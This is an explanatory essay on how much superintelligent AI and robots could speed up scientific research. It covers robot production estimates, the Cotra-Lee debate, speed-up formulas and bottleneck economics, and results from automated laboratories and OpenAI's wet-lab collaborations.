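However, robots don't have to build the first ten million robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how fast ordinary companies with human managers and workers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. China can build a factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In the West a new factory usually takes at least two years, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

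Most of a robot's parts are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears between its motors and joints, are scarce. The world makes about three million reducers of one important type a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so that is enough for at most around 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think production could grow ten to thirtyfold if demand were high enough.

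If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At the higher rates, the world would have ten million humanoids around four years after demand took off. That is half the time it would take to reach ten million by starting with 40,000 robots and doubling the number every year. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which is well within what the car industry already manages. Robots building robots would matter more later, when there started to be too few people to staff more factories.

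One reader of Forethought's article objects that cheap robot labour would make energy and raw materials scarce and expensive. Another points out that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make new panels. Others think the estimates are much too slow, since a superintelligence could invent better energy sources, and duckweed, which runs on sunlight, can double in days. In response to the worry about materials, Forethought says that shortages have never capped economic growth. That is only moderately reassuring, because economies have never doubled every year.

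### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee discuss when AI could sustain itself without people. If everyone died in a plague, the AI would have to keep its power stations running, repair its machines, mine quartz, make new chips and keep increasing its own numbers. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

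Most of this gap is about how quickly AI could be put to use once it is clever enough. According to Cotra, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years but too few bodies to use them. But in an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra wrote that physical bottlenecks and regulation would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI has these abilities. She expects companies to have automated much of the work with earlier systems by then.

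Cotra argues that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, so if their bodies are good enough, one can extrapolate production as people do for solar panels. Lee doesn't think they are good enough, particularly the hands. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

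Lee's growth rate is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it is close to Forethought's estimate. Growing from 40,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 11 doublings, so doing it in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 11 to 21 months. The two sides disagree more about when this growth starts, and Lee thinks it hasn't started yet.

**Repair.** Lee's example is a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and the owner has to send it back to the factory. Ten million such robots would need about 1.4 million repairs a day. Human technicians could not keep up, but if robots could do each repair on the spot in four hours, repairs would take only about 3% of the robots' working time. So frequent breakdowns matter most if repairs need skills that robots lack, or if the parts are expensive.

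Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs while people do what is left, such as carrying parts to a robot arm or fixing it. Those remaining tasks are scattered around the world, and include climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a building and dealing with a problem at a mine in Chile. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could do everything that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

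Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do the remaining tasks. AI first mastered narrow intellectual tasks such as chess, then learned to write essays, answer questions and program at about the same time, after training on a very wide range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same course. The disagreement is about how well robots can apply what they learn from some tasks to others. A robot that could learn an unfamiliar repair from a manual could handle scattered tasks, but today's robots still need separate training for most chores.

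Making advanced chips depends on tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

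Cotra replies that chip companies could make a lot of money by automating this work, so developers would probably have trained AI on it before anyone vanished. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automation would be so profitable, because he expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. Clara Collier, the moderator, points out that a shortage of suitably trained people is a recurring obstacle to making chips in the United States.

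Lee's thought experiment is a good objection if AI has to manage without people, but a weaker one to robots arriving soon after superintelligence, because engineers would still be there and could explain their work or wear cameras while doing it. Robots also need less of this knowledge than AI chips do, since their hardest parts to obtain are gears, which have tolerances measured in micrometres rather than nanometres.

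Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has data on how fast a superintelligence could invent such machines, so this part of the disagreement will be hard to settle in advance.

The rest should become clearer within a few years. Cotra would expect robots to take longer if general-purpose robot models stopped improving, and would like to see a graph of progress in robot hands. Lee would expect them sooner if humanoids became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Shipments in 2026 were several times higher than a year earlier, which supports Cotra's view, but Tesla was still struggling to make Optimus reliably at the end of the year, which supports Lee's view on repair.

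## How much of research can be sped up by thinking alone?

If capable robots arrive a few years after superintelligence, research will go through a period when thinking is almost unlimited but people still have to do the physical work. How much research speeds up in those years depends on how much of it is thinking. Mathematics is nearly all thinking, but most of a five-year medical trial is spent waiting.

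### A formula for the speed-up

Suppose a project's time divides into thinking (c, for cognition), hands-on work (h) and waiting (w), as shares that add up to 1. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast and robots make the hands-on work r times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (c/s + h/r + w)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The same calculation applies to automated AI research. When experiments have to wait for chips, that wait limits how much faster the research can go.

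The table applies the formula to two invented projects, with illustrative values of s = 100 and r = 10. The value of r is optimistic because robots today typically take longer than people, though several robots could share the work.

| | Mostly thinking | Mostly hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, hands-on work, waiting | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Speed-up with AI alone | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Speed-up with robots alone | 1.2 | 2.2 |
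| Speed-up with both | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Faster AI would hardly change these results. If thinking took no time, AI alone would only double the speed of the first project. Even with infinitely fast AI and robots, waiting would limit the first project to 3.3 times its original speed and the second to five times.

Robots also speed up research more when AI is already doing the thinking. In the hands-on project, adding robots multiplies the speed by 2.2 when people do the thinking and by 3 when AI does.

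The formula assumes that the three kinds of time follow one another. But scientists often plan the next experiment while the current one is running, and thinking faster won't finish the project sooner if the thinking already fits into the waiting time. The formula also assumes that the project needs the same experiments no matter who plans it, which is a much more controversial assumption.

### What surveys measure

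Surveys of how researchers spend their time don't fit these categories well. In a survey used in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), professors at major American universities expected to spend an average of 20 hours a week on research over the next five years (38% of their working time), seven on raising money, and 24 on everything else, such as teaching and administration. Only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and it didn't divide research into thinking and hands-on work. Still, their estimates suggest that if AI did all the fundraising, professors could spend 35% more time on research, even if the AI did no research itself.

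A survey about recycling comes closer to measuring hands-on work. *Waste Reduction Behaviors at Home, at Work, and on Holiday* asked 213 laboratory workers, most of them in the UK, what share of their working time they spent in the laboratory. The average was 44%. If they did only hands-on work in the laboratory and only thinking elsewhere, AI alone would make them 2.2 times as fast and robots alone 1.7 times. But people also think in laboratories, so the share of hands-on work is probably lower.

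At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, researchers often spend 50–80% of their time on experiments, data analysis and writing papers, according to *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024). That range combines thinking with hands-on work, so we can't use it to estimate c and h separately.

These surveys count working hours, not the time projects spend waiting. A researcher whose cells need a week to grow works on something else that week, so the surveys don't record the delay. To fill in the formula properly, researchers would have to follow projects instead of people and record what was holding each project up from day to day.

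### Thinkism

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." His essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out protein folding in a few hours, emails some laboratories to order proteins, and has working nanotechnology two days later.

"Thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part," Kelly writes. Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting the data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run faster, but scientists would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

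Part of that scenario has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This supports both sides. AlphaFold got its results by computation, but it learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring, and nanotechnology did not follow within days.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a superintelligence could make experiments faster and more efficient, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. Such a superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser intelligence would need a thousand to learn. The reply points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783, which suggests that what they lacked was the idea.

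The reply's other main example is the Second World War, when, by its estimate, innovation went three or four times as fast as before. This shows that the pace of research isn't fixed, but governments were also spending far more money and employing far more scientists, so the example is weak evidence about how much thinking alone can speed up research.

Kelly later added, in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, that persistent researchers sometimes beat the cleverest ones by repeating an experiment until it works. This is a weak objection to AI, which doesn't get bored. The rest of Kelly's argument is stronger, but he accepts that AI would speed up science and questions only how much.

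### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tries to estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much intelligence alone could speed up biology. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning how much you gain by adding a bit more of one ingredient. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. More intelligence likewise helps less when something else limits progress, and Amodei lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, unpredictability (some systems are too chaotic to forecast), restrictions set by people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

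Amodei still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He reasons that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and drive perhaps more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that these discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

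But CRISPR's potential is much easier to see in hindsight. In 1990, an AI would have had to pick it out from thousands of other odd facts about bacteria, many of which would have looked just as promising until someone tested them. Amodei allows for some of this. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

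Critics have called Amodei's estimate both too high and too low. A reply on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years, when it could become far smarter. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish.

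EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has already added many researchers. If more minds were enough, science should have accelerated. Instead, economists have found falling research productivity in a range of fields, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) recount in *AI in Science*. This is a good reason to doubt that a million more ordinary researchers would transform science. It is weaker evidence about AI that is better than any human researcher, especially if Amodei is right that a few exceptional people make most of the big discoveries.

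### Could better thinking replace experiments?

The best reply to Kelly is that good thinking reduces the number of experiments. If AI needs only one experiment where people would need k, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (c/s + (h/r + w)/k)

With k = 3, AI alone makes the first invented project 5.8 times as fast, up from 2.0. It makes the hands-on project 3.7 times as fast, up from 1.2, compared with 2.2 for robots alone. AI would match robots on the hands-on project if it made only 43% of the experiments unnecessary.

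There is some evidence about k from materials science, where algorithms already choose experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compare such algorithms with other methods. Most of the algorithms build a statistical model of the results so far and use it to pick the next experiment. The review measures their advantage with an acceleration factor:

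AF = n_ref / n_AL

Here n_AL is the number of experiments the algorithm takes to reach a given result, and n_ref is the number the other method takes. The median was 6. The algorithms tended to save more experiments when there were more ingredients or settings to vary.

Suppose a chemist wants a material that is better than 99% of the possibilities. Choosing at random, the chemist would need 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because 0.99^69 is about one half. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

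However, these studies most often compared the algorithm with random choice, and relatively few tested it against human experts. Chemists don't choose at random, so the advantage over a good scientist is probably well below sixfold. Many studies also replayed old experiments instead of doing new ones. But these algorithms use very little knowledge of chemistry compared with a superintelligence, which ought to make better choices. A factor of three over human experts therefore seems plausible for this kind of search.

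It would be less plausible in other kinds of research. Cutting the number of experiments saves waiting time only if they would have run one after another. A biologist who grows 96 samples side by side overnight would still wait overnight for 32. If k = 3 applied only to the hands-on work in the first project, AI alone would make that project 2.7 times as fast rather than 5.8.

Some projects also depend on one experiment that nobody can skip, or need data that existing experiments can't provide. Sometimes researchers need an experiment to convince other people. A drug regulator won't approve a medicine just because an AI is confident it would pass a trial.

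Agrawal's team has a different formula, which helps to explain why the quality of thinking can matter more than its speed:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

Each term measures how productive scientists are at one stage of research. To find a drug, for instance, scientists might ask what could bind to a faulty protein, identify a promising family of molecules, design particular candidates and then test them. Because the terms multiply, doubling the share of designs that work doubles productivity, even if tests get no faster. Doubling the speed of design might save only a few days. But once nearly every candidate works, better designs can't raise the success rate much further, and scientists still have to test each one.

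### Weak links

Economists apply an argument like Kelly's to the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of essential tasks. A scarce task is a "weak link" because unlimited amounts of everything else can't make up for it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers carry out enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

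Agrawal's team cites Charles Jones's estimate that thinking accounts for roughly a third of the value of economic output, so even an infinite supply of it would raise output by only 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the idea to research. Its model assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings, and the rest to people. The table shows how much AI could speed up research on the same budget if it became infinitely good at some of the tasks.

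| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of those that people don't do now | 1.44 |
| All of those that people don't do now | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of people's tasks | 4 |
| The same, plus 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

The second result is 1.5², or 2.25, rather than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law would give, because the model assumes laboratories can put the money they save into the remaining tasks. But more money doesn't make cells divide faster, so Amdahl's law is a better guide when waiting is the main problem.

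The range of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. To speed up research tenfold in this model, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks, even if it were infinitely good at them. A superintelligence without robots might do that in a field where most people work at desks, but not in one where most work at lab benches.

These ceilings depend heavily on a parameter called θ (theta), which measures how badly a slow task holds back the rest. Benjamin Jones uses −1, the typical value from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. At −0.5, the ceiling of 4 would become 8. The earlier study looked at differences between people in a team, so its value may not apply when one member is a superintelligence.

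Some everyday evidence also points to strong bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones notes that his computer does a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. He adds that progress in one field may run into another bottleneck outside it. If cancer were cured, for example, people would still die of heart disease or dementia.

The main disagreement is over whether the weak links will stay weak. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. If slow trials were delaying new medicines, people would use AI to speed up trials. AI might also make ideas easier to find, which the model doesn't allow for.

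Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Charles Jones about how much such constraints will slow growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

Coey's objection seems right about hands-on work, because a superintelligence could help design robots if a shortage of manual labor were holding research back. The objection seems less convincing about waiting, because some delays come from what researchers are studying.

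### Six fields compared

How much AI and robots would help therefore varies greatly between fields. The entries below are rough judgements, since the surveys don't measure these shares.

| Field | What takes most of the time | AI alone | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Thinking | Enormous help | No help |
| Software | Thinking and running programs | A lot of help | Almost no help |
| Materials | Making and testing samples | Some help, more if it avoids bad samples | A lot of help |
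| Drug discovery before trials | Laboratory work, waiting for cells and animals | A lot of help if its candidates are better | Help with laboratory work |
| Particle physics | Building machines and collecting data | Little help without new data | Perhaps some help with construction |
| Clinical trials | Waiting for patients' results | Help only if it changes the drug or the trial | Almost no help |

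**Mathematics and software.** AI has already proved theorems that people couldn't, without doing any physical work. But when thinking is very fast, even a little waiting limits the speedup. If a mathematical project were 98% thinking and 2% waiting for other people, AI that thought 100 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of about 34.

Software can be both written and tested on a computer, so an AI can write, run and fix a program thousands of times without a physical experiment. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts this with drugs and computer chips, where testing involves physical processes. Software testing is slower for programs that take weeks to run, such as those that train large AI models, and for products whose success depends on how customers react.

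**Materials and drugs.** Researchers usually have to mix, heat and measure a new alloy or battery material before they can be sure how it behaves, so combining robots with better choices would help most here. With both, and k = 3, the hypothetical hands-on project would go about 11 times as fast, compared with 3.7 times with AI alone.

Drug discovery involves more waiting. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, and that animal experiments can take months. AI can still save a lot of time by finding a better molecule before these tests begin. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut the time to design a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. If a drug needed five years of design and laboratory work followed by five years of trials, eliminating the first five years would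 only halve the total.

Kelly and Amodei largely agree about particle physics. Kelly says even physicists a thousand times as smart would learn nothing new without a collider. Amodei says today's physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He adds that a superintelligence might not do much better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

A superintelligence might notice something in old data that everyone else had missed. But if two theories predict the same results in every experiment so far, thinking about those results can't show which is right. Robots could help build the machine that would settle the question, but physicists would still have to run it long enough to see rare events.

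Suppose a clinical trial follows patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks, and each patient visits a clinic four times a year for two hours. Each patient's visits take up 40 of the trial's nearly 44,000 hours. Robots that worked ten times as fast as nurses would save 36 hours per patient, but the trial would still take five years because it has to observe what happens to patients over that time. Robots could help run more trials at once, which would produce more results each year, but no single result would arrive sooner.

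Thinking can do more by changing what needs testing. Amodei argues that many trials are long and large because the drugs barely work, and distinguishing a small benefit from chance takes many patients. As a rule of thumb, a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients, who take less time to recruit. Covid vaccines that worked very well received approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

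But researchers in those trials could count infections within months. Measuring the full effect of a drug against ageing might take decades, unless scientists found a marker, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicted it. AI might well find a good candidate in existing medical records, but researchers would probably still need at least some long trials to be confident that changing the marker also made people live longer.

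## What have automated laboratories achieved?

Automated laboratories are the best place to test whether research is limited by thinking or by physical labor. Machines there carry out the experiments, and software may also choose the next ones, but published results usually don't separate the two contributions. If a laboratory finds a better recipe after 30,000 tests, the improvement may be due to how well the software chose the tests or to how many the machines could run.

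### The loop

A laboratory that chooses its own experiments repeats four steps:

1. Software proposes a batch of experiments.
2. Machines run them.
3. Instruments measure the results.
4. The software updates its view of what works, then proposes the next batch.

In ordinary automation, machines just work through a list that a person wrote in advance. If the software is a statistical model, it gives each untested recipe x a predicted result, μ(x), and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, σ(x). A common rule is to test the recipe with the highest

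score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how strongly the software favours recipes it knows little about. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60% for one recipe, give or take 2, and 50% for another, give or take 15. If κ is 1, they score 62 and 65, so the laboratory tests the recipe with the lower prediction because it might turn out much better.

A language model can do the same job by reasoning about the results in words. Its training also covered a lot of chemistry, so it can suggest an ingredient that isn't on the list.

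### Fixed arms and standard plates

Most automated laboratories do without general-purpose robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a typical laboratory, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. It consists of carts, each with a single instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator. A jointed arm on each cart moves samples in and out of the instrument, and a track carries them between carts. The samples sit in standard-size plastic plates with 384 small wells, which liquid-dispensing machines fill. The arms only have to pick up these plates, so Ginkgo doesn't need robots that can handle objects of different shapes.

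Other laboratories look different but use the same method. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* reports that a production line called LineOne makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per working day. North Carolina State University's PoLARIS makes tiny crystals by pushing liquids through narrow channels. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells.

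One exception is Dr. Mind, a two-armed robot in Shenzhen. *Shenzhen's AI robot scientist speeds up key materials research* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) describes how it opens a centrifuge, picks up test tubes, places them so that they balance, and closes the tubes again without help. This is much closer to how a person uses a laboratory, although a single procedure is a long way from general-purpose work.

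People do whatever the fixed machines can't. When a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops work overnight at Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes new materials, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the A-Lab's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo, told Scientific American that automation in his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's cars were five years ago.

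### Adam and the A-Lab

Automated laboratories have been choosing their own experiments since at least 2009, when Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales described Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes are responsible for certain enzymes, then tested them by growing different strains. The group confirmed some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

The A-Lab became much better known in 2023, when its creators announced that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Software picked compounds that were stable according to calculations, and language models trained on published papers suggested recipes for them. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* describes how robotic arms moved the samples between three stations for preparing, heating and examining them. If a recipe failed, an algorithm proposed a different one.

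The A-Lab identified what it had made by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. However, different arrangements can produce similar diffraction patterns. Two metals, for example, might take fixed places in a crystal or be scattered at random over the same places. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, which would leave about 14 of the 41.

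The A-Lab's creators, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later published *Author Correction*, which acknowledges concerns about both the structures and the claims of novelty. According to a summary on the website Briefly, by "novel" they had meant new to the laboratory's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and still believe that the A-Lab was right about 36 of 40 compounds, with four inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts 36 successes from 57 targets. So the critics were right about novelty, but the two groups still seem to disagree about how many structures the A-Lab identified correctly.

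The robotic arms worked. The weak point was interpreting the results, and faster arms would only have produced more samples to interpret. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, while people decide what it should investigate.

Several newer companies are trying the same approach. Periodic Labs wants to discover a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance and needs less extreme cold than other superconductors. Contrary Research reports that Periodic's first laboratory also works with powders, and one of the company's founders, Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, co-wrote the A-Lab paper. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a materials laboratory in the UK for 2026 that would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. At 200 a day, it would get through the A-Lab's 58 targets in about seven hours.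 These are goals rather than results. Lila Sciences, another start-up, says it developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of what the leading effort cost, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

### Three projects with OpenAI's models

OpenAI's collaborations with three biotechnology and chemistry companies provide more detailed evidence. A language model proposed the experiments in all three, but the amount of machinery varied widely.

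| | Making proteins | Copying DNA | Improving a drug-making reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner and model | Ginkgo, GPT-5 | Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 | Molecule.one, GPT-5.4 |
| Experiments | More than 36,000 mixtures | 57 protocols | 10,080 reactions |
| Who ran them | Mostly machines | People | Mostly machines |
| Compared with | Best published recipe | Standard protocol | Reaction before the change |
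| Gain | Cost per gram down 40% | 79 times as many correct copies from the same DNA | Average yield up from 16.6% to 25.2% |

The gains don't show which project was most successful, because the starting points differ. Other researchers had already worked hard on the protein recipe, so there was less room to improve it.

**Making proteins.** Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with an extract of broken-up cells and many chemicals. GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible. Each plate had 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out, and the laboratory prepared the rest, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. The six main rounds used 480 plates and took six months.

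The campaign used about 144,000 samples. Even at one minute each, which is optimistic for a mixture with a dozen ingredients, a technician would have needed 2,400 hours to prepare them, more than a working year. The six 20-hour waiting periods totaled only five days.

The 40% saving is harder to divide between GPT-5 and everyone else. The quantity that GPT-5 had to reduce was

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

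The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 per gram. The best new one cost about $1,283 and produced 3.04 grams, or $422 per gram. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the old cost, and at the paper's prices, using less of them accounts for roughly $330 of the $390 saved per litre. But GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, because the laboratory normally added the same amounts of extract and DNA to every mixture. GPT-5's achievement was to find combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein even with less extract.

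The results also improved sharply in the fourth round, after Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the extract and the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, and the paper containing the best published recipe. These changes came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But GPT-5 showed some insight before it saw that paper, because it had already asked for several ingredients that turned out to be important in the published recipe.

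Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 proposed. People also tested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the 40% figure comes from those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the result covers only one protein and one system. When the team tried one of the good mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them.

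In OpenAI's project with Red Queen Bio, people did nearly all the physical work. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 suggested improvements to a routine procedure in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. Scientists carried out its suggestions and uploaded the data, but gave it no advice beyond answering questions.

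GPT-5 proposed 44 ways of joining the DNA over five rounds, and the best was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard method. It also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, in a single round with no feedback, and one of these was 36 times as efficient. Together, the two changes gave the 79-fold gain. So most of the improvement came from the single round rather than from learning over many rounds.

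The winning idea was to concentrate the cells before adding the DNA. Biologists generally avoid handling these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile, although some had used a similar method at an earlier stage. Anyone with a centrifuge could have tried it, so the idea was evidently what was missing, and hiring two or three more technicians wouldn't have supplied it.

The first screen measured each protocol only once, and choosing the highest of many single measurements tends to favor lucky results. When the scientists retested the eight best joining methods, many did worse than before. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats.

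The same project also compared a robot with people doing the same lab work. The robot followed both the standard protocol and one of GPT-5's early improvements to it, using a camera to find its equipment and a language model to turn written instructions into actions. When the robot did the work, the new protocol was 2.13 times as good as the standard one, close to the 2.39 times measured when people did it. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

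A clumsy robot can therefore still identify the better protocol, since its clumsiness affects both, but the result will be less certain. The random error in a count of N colonies is about 1/√N of the count, or 5% with 400 colonies and 16% with 40. The robot would have to repeat its experiments more often, and it would be a poor choice if someone needed the colonies themselves.

**Improving a reaction.** Molecule.one's system had both machines and a more open-ended goal. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked with Molecule.one's own AI to generate and rank thousands of research proposals. Chemists chose four of the highest-ranked proposals. One, which surprised them, was to add a mild oxidant to a reaction that often gives poor yields.

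The additive raised the share of reactions with a yield above 30% from 15.6% to 37.5%, and a cheaper relative did nearly as well. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, and the yield rose for 11 of them. Experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved the third. Three successes out of four is impressive, but the chemists who chose the proposals deserve some of the credit. They also corrected the experimental plans, most importantly by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants.

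A chemist doing three per working day would have needed about 13 years to run all 10,080 reactions. But a chemist who already had the idea could have tested ten oxidants on 14 pairs of materials in about nine weeks, and those 140 reactions would probably have been enough to notice such a large effect. The machines' main contribution was to show how widely the additive works, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it on a new molecule.

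### Could random choices have done as well?

The headline comparisons in these projects all measure a new recipe against an old one, so they don't show whether GPT-5 chose experiments better than another method would have. A fair test would give both methods the same number of experiments and compare their best results.

Sheer numbers can look a lot like cleverness. If someone tests n recipes at random, the chance that at least one is in the best fraction q is

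1 − (1 − q)^n

Ginkgo's six main rounds tested 29,527 mixtures, and that many chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including one in the best ten-thousandth, compared with about 0.1% for 13 random protocols. The Red Queen Bio result is therefore better evidence of good choices, despite the much smaller experiment. It isn't proof, because 13 sensible suggestions from a biologist would also beat 13 random ones. Even mixtures in the best ten-thousandth might be worse than the published recipe, in which case GPT-5's choices mattered at Ginkgo too.

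The best general measurement is still from a review by Adesiji and colleagues, which found a median sixfold reduction in the number of experiments needed, mostly compared with choosing experiments at random. If the same ratio had applied at Ginkgo, six months of experiments would have taken three years with random choice. But the review mostly covers statistical algorithms rather than language models.

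Smith and colleagues report a small test of AI judgement. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in later rounds without any scoring. The scoring therefore had no obvious benefit, although the model that proposed the experiments was useful. This fits the evidence from AI research, where models are better at doing experiments than at judging which ones are worth doing.

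### Advice without skilled hands

In Red Queen Bio's laboratory, experienced scientists carried out GPT-5's ideas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance with beginners. The study gave 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

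The AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and expert forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

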